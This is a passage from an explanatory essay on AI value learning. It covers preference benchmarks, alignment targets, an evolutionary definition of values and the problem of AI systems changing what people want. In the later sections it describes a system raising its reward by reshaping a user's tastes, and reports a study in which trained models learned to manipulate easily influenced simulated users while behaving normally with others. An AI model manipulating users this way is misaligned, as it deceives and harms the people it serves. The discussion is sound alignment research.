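Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An AI assistant might learn that she values making her own medical decisions, or only that she likes family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of lesson language models draw.

Nine models received 5, 20 or 40 examples of choices by an invented user, who always chose an option that combined a particular value with a superficial feature. For example, the user might prefer an AI that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The test question then swapped the features, so that the AI that avoids harm wrote informally and the one that promotes justice wrote formally. On average, the models predicted that the user would choose the option with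 the preferred value in only 30% of tests, when guessing would give 50%. All nine scored below 50%.

Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Giving them more examples made almost no difference. That isn't surprising, because every example fitted both explanations equally well, so 40 were no more informative than five. The benchmark measures which of the two explanations a model defaults to, and the models usually defaulted to style.

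Ashkinaze and colleagues call this a worst case, since values and superficial features rarely correlate perfectly in real life. They also accept that predicting the value isn't always the reasonable answer. People who checked the material matched the user's value to the right option 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, so the figure isn't a human score on the same test. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

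Even a perfect score would not show whether human preferences have an intrinsic core. The researchers invented the users and decided in advance which of their preferences were deep, taking these from Schwartz's values and a philosopher's list of moral duties. A model that generalised every value correctly could learn the woman's devotion to family duty without showing whether she would have had it after a different childhood.

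*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) reports that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals, which at first looks like a core found in data from real people. The researchers began with 18,319 cases in which a person had compared two chatbot answers and picked one. They asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest reasons for these choices, and it produced 4,469 different ones. The model then grouped similar reasons into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of cases. The most common were clarity (48% of cases), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

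The 21 categories cover 89% of the suggested reasons, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the difference between people they explain. A supermarket could likewise find that 21 types of product make up 89% of its sales without learning how its customers differ.

There is some evidence that the categories describe the choices well. When 50 people judged why the original users had preferred one answer in some of the same comparisons, they chose "other reason(s)" only about 8% of the time. But like GPT-4o, they were explaining strangers' choices. The original comparisons also included many technical questions and some weak chatbots, so it's natural that clear and accurate answers often won. Someone who wants her code to work will want an accurate answer whatever her values are. There are also few categories partly because the instructions said to merge similar reasons, just as describing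 a priest's ambition as a wish for respect makes it look more stable. The data also doesn't cover how people grew up.

### One user and four targets

Even if a machine could read someone's preferences perfectly, its designers would still have to decide which preferences it should serve. Suppose the woman asks an AI assistant to deal with the job offer. The table compares what the assistant would do in each of her two lives, depending on its target.

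| Target | Raised by her parents | Raised by the adoptive family |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | Turn down the job and find help with her father's care | Accept the job and arrange the move |
| Reflective preferences | Help her think it through and act on her conclusion | Do the same, perhaps with a different conclusion |
| Evolved shared core | Protect her and her father from serious harm, but give no view on the job | Do the same |
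| Fair terms | Look for an arrangement that everyone affected could accept | Do the same, though they might accept a different one |

Serving present preferences is the simplest approach, and the woman can correct the assistant if it misunderstands her. This approach treats both of her lives equally, because each version of her gets what she wants. But it would serve even a preference that depends on deception. If her parents had kept her at home with false stories about crime in the city, an assistant with this target would have no reason to mention the real figures.

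An assistant that served her reflective preferences would tell her. It could also find out what a carer would cost and how often she could visit, and ask whether that changed her mind. A more ambitious version would predict what she would decide after ideal reflection and act on that. The prediction could depend on the order in which the imagined woman heard the arguments, as in the example with two arguments, and she might not recognise the result as her own. The modest version seems better for most purposes, since it leaves the decision to her.

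The evolved core leads to the same advice in both lives because it contains only what the two women share. Both presumably care about their families, their own safety and what other people think of them. Those concerns rule out leaving a sick man without food, but they don't settle whether his daughter should take a job.

Fair terms matter most when other people are involved. Her father may want her at home, while her brother thinks she has done enough. Li reports a proposal by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) that AI systems should follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected could agree to, instead of trying to satisfy everybody's preferences. For example, a hospital system would have to respect both nurses' training in patient advocacy and doctors' emphasis on accurate diagnosis. Averaging the two groups' preferences might lose what matters to each. For the family,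 fair terms might mean that the brother takes over for part of the year.

This approach depends the least of the four on whether people have a core, because people with very different upbringings can still make agreements. But they may disagree about what is fair. A family that expects elders to decide will want a different procedure from one that gives each adult a vote. Li also warns that taking part in such decisions requires time and organisation, which disadvantaged groups often lack. Someone still has to decide who counts as affected and stop stronger parties from pressuring weaker ones into agreement.

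These targets are compatible. The assistant could normally do what the woman asks, offer information when she seems to lack it, refuse to help with anything nearly everyone would regard as a disaster, and involve her brother when the plan depends on him. It could do all this without knowing which of her two upbringings produced her real preferences.

### Dearnaley's evolutionary definition

Roger Dearnaley defended the third target in 2026. He considers coherent extrapolated volition too loosely defined for anyone to know whether it leads to a single answer, and he wanted a clearer starting point for value learning. He proposed defining human values through evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped behaviour. His definition covers the moral intuitions that nearly all people have because of shared genes, and simpler tastes, such as a liking for flowers, the seashore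 and warm weather.

A value-learning machine would start from this definition and investigate the details as a scientist would. It could derive predictions from evolutionary theory, then test them with psychological experiments and genetic studies. Dearnaley thinks the theory should also help explain when people go wrong, since evolved responses are less reliable in conditions unlike those in which they evolved. An appetite for sugar was useful when sweet food was scarce, but now it contributes to diabetes.

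He wants the machine to hold these values on behalf of humans, not itself. He compares AI to a beaver's dam, which has no interests of its own but which natural selection has shaped indirectly for the beaver's benefit. An evolved animal will always look after itself to some extent, but engineers can try to build a machine whose only final goal is people's well-being. Such a machine would support every human's right not to be killed without claiming the same right for itself.

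Dearnaley accepts that evolved intuitions don't provide a complete ranking of outcomes. They provide a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Suppose there are three possible futures: a free society (F), a close-knit one (C) and human extinction (X). If nearly everyone shares an aversion to extinction but people disagree about freedom and cohesion, the ordering contains only

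F ≻ X and C ≻ X,

where ≻ means "is better than". A machine could rank F above C or C above F without contradicting it. The definition is silent here because it includes only what people have in common. Dearnaley would add conditional rules where these turn out to be evolved, such as the suggestion, mentioned earlier, that people who grow up in a society in danger give more weight to cohesion.

One commenter objected that human values conflict so much that they are "a problem not a solution", and that a definition of value should at least let someone make a decision. Dearnaley replied that he meant only the part on which people agree. The commenter answered that on values people can't satisfy separately, politics looks closer to an even split. If so, the definition won't settle many of the questions people most want answered. That may be acceptable for a safety rule, but an assistant that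 has to help write an inheritance law needs a way to handle disagreement too.

The commenter also objected that evolved values include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own group, whereas concern for all humanity developed late and is unusual. Dearnaley replied that in a connected world with nuclear weapons, intelligent people should extend the idea of the tribe to the whole species. This is sensible advice, but it comes from reflecting on evolved loyalties. The commenter also pointed out that technologically advanced groups are destroying each other now. Another commenter thought the proposal continued coherent extrapolated volition, because someone still has to extend evolved values to new situations. Dearnaley largely agreed. He thinks the ability to reflect on and change values also evolved in humans, so he would keep a smaller role for extrapolation.

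It is also unclear whether shared genes produce shared values. The first commenter noted that members of one species have different blood types and might have different ethical types too. Dearnaley admitted that he hadn't specified what to do if, say, 2–4% of people carried gene variants that gave them different values. Genetic evidence suggests that thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on personality, so people probably differ by degrees, with no clear line between a normal majority and a small exceptional group.

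Schwartz and Bardi found broad agreement on values across countries, which gives the proposal some support, but this agreement may come from problems that every society faces rather than from shared genes. A machine that included only values with a proven evolutionary origin might have to leave out some that nearly everyone holds.

### When the machine can change the target

Any target that depends on what people want has a further weakness, which Dearnaley calls the mutable values problem: the machine may be able to influence what they want. An AI system with a fixed goal should normally resist having it replaced, because it would then be less likely to achieve the original goal. But if its goal is to give people whatever they want, it can change what they want without changing its goal. Dearnaley compares such a system to someone who aims to wear the latest fashions and so buys new clothes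 every year. If this person could also decide what became fashionable, they might choose whatever was cheapest.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues gave the problem a formal statement. In a simplified version, θₜ stands for a person's preferences on day t and aₜ for what the machine does that day. The machine tries to maximise

R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + … + R(a_T; θ_T),

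where each day's preferences depend on the previous day's preferences and on what the machine did. Most value-learning methods assume that θ stays the same. If it doesn't, a system can raise its total by choosing actions that lead to more easily satisfied preferences, even though nobody designed it to manipulate anyone.

Suppose a user of a video service likes documentaries, but the service has only a few good ones, and she rates them 6 out of 10. She would rate short clips 2. If the service shows her clips anyway, her ratings average 4 over the first ten days, and by then she has developed a taste for clips and rates them 9. The service can compare showing her documentaries with showing her clips in several ways.

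| How the service scores the plan | Documentaries | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| By her taste on each of 100 days | 600 | 850 |
| By her taste at the start, over 100 days | 600 | 200 |
| By her taste at the end, over 100 days | 600 | 900 |
| By her taste on each day, over ten days only | 60 | 40 |

A service that uses her current ratings and plans 100 days ahead will change her taste. If it plans only ten days ahead, it will leave her with her documentaries, because changing her taste brings a net gain only after the sixteenth day. Carroll and colleagues found that shorter planning horizons can partly reduce unwanted influence. A short horizon also makes the system worse at anything that takes time.

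Using her original taste also prevents the change. But suppose the clips were piano lessons, which bore her at first and later give her great pleasure. The numbers could be the same, yet most people would be glad if someone had encouraged her to continue. A rule that relies only on her original taste would stop the lessons as well as the clips. A rule that allows a change only if all versions of her agree that it is better would usually block both.

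Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change, and found that each either allows undesirable influence or leads to too much caution. The table suggests why. The ratings don't record the difference between the lessons and the clips, so a formula that uses only ratings can't distinguish them.

Later experiments suggest that the incentive can affect language models. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained models to get good feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate users who were easy to influence, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. The study shows that this training can reward manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how often real people are affected.

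*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 participants, provides stronger evidence that AI systems can persuade real people. Conversations with language models could shift participants' political opinions, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A new opinion on one political issue doesn't prove that someone's lasting values have changed. But a system that talks to the same person every day for years would have far more opportunity to change those values than it would in a single conversation.

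Dearnaley considers several ways to keep the target from drifting. A machine could serve the values people would have if AI had never influenced them, but a society that had banned AI would probably be unusually cautious in other ways too. It could serve the values people held just before very capable AI appeared, but those people would have had few considered views about later inventions. Averaging people's values over a long period would only slow the drift.

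*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that designers should regulate how AI systems change preferences instead of treating preferences as a fixed target. It divides preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, all of which can change. Even asking people what they want can influence the answer. Schools and anti-smoking campaigns also change preferences deliberately, and many people approve of that. The paper therefore proposes judging changes by whether a person's values remain coherent, rest on good information, survive reflection, stay free of manipulation and leave the person able to act in an uncertain world.

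These standards would probably favour the piano over the clips, but they bring back the difficulty of choosing a process of reflection. They can also conflict. For example, someone who reads widely about her religion may become better informed but less sure of what she values.

Sotala sees this flexibility as an opportunity. If a person's conflicting values could be reconciled in several ways, a machine might nudge her towards the combination that is easiest to satisfy, or towards one that more people could agree on. He would allow this only if she would approve of it by her existing values, and he notes that some people would rather resolve their conflicts without help. Without the requirement for approval, the machine would be doing the same thing as the video service.

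She should also approve the change before it happens, knowing what it involves, because someone who already loves the clips will probably approve of having come to love them. The service would have to tell her that it planned to change her taste and that this would make her easier to please. If she still agreed, it would be hard to call the result manipulation. If she instead asked for her documentaries back, her request would give the machine better evidence of what she wants than 100 days of ratings.
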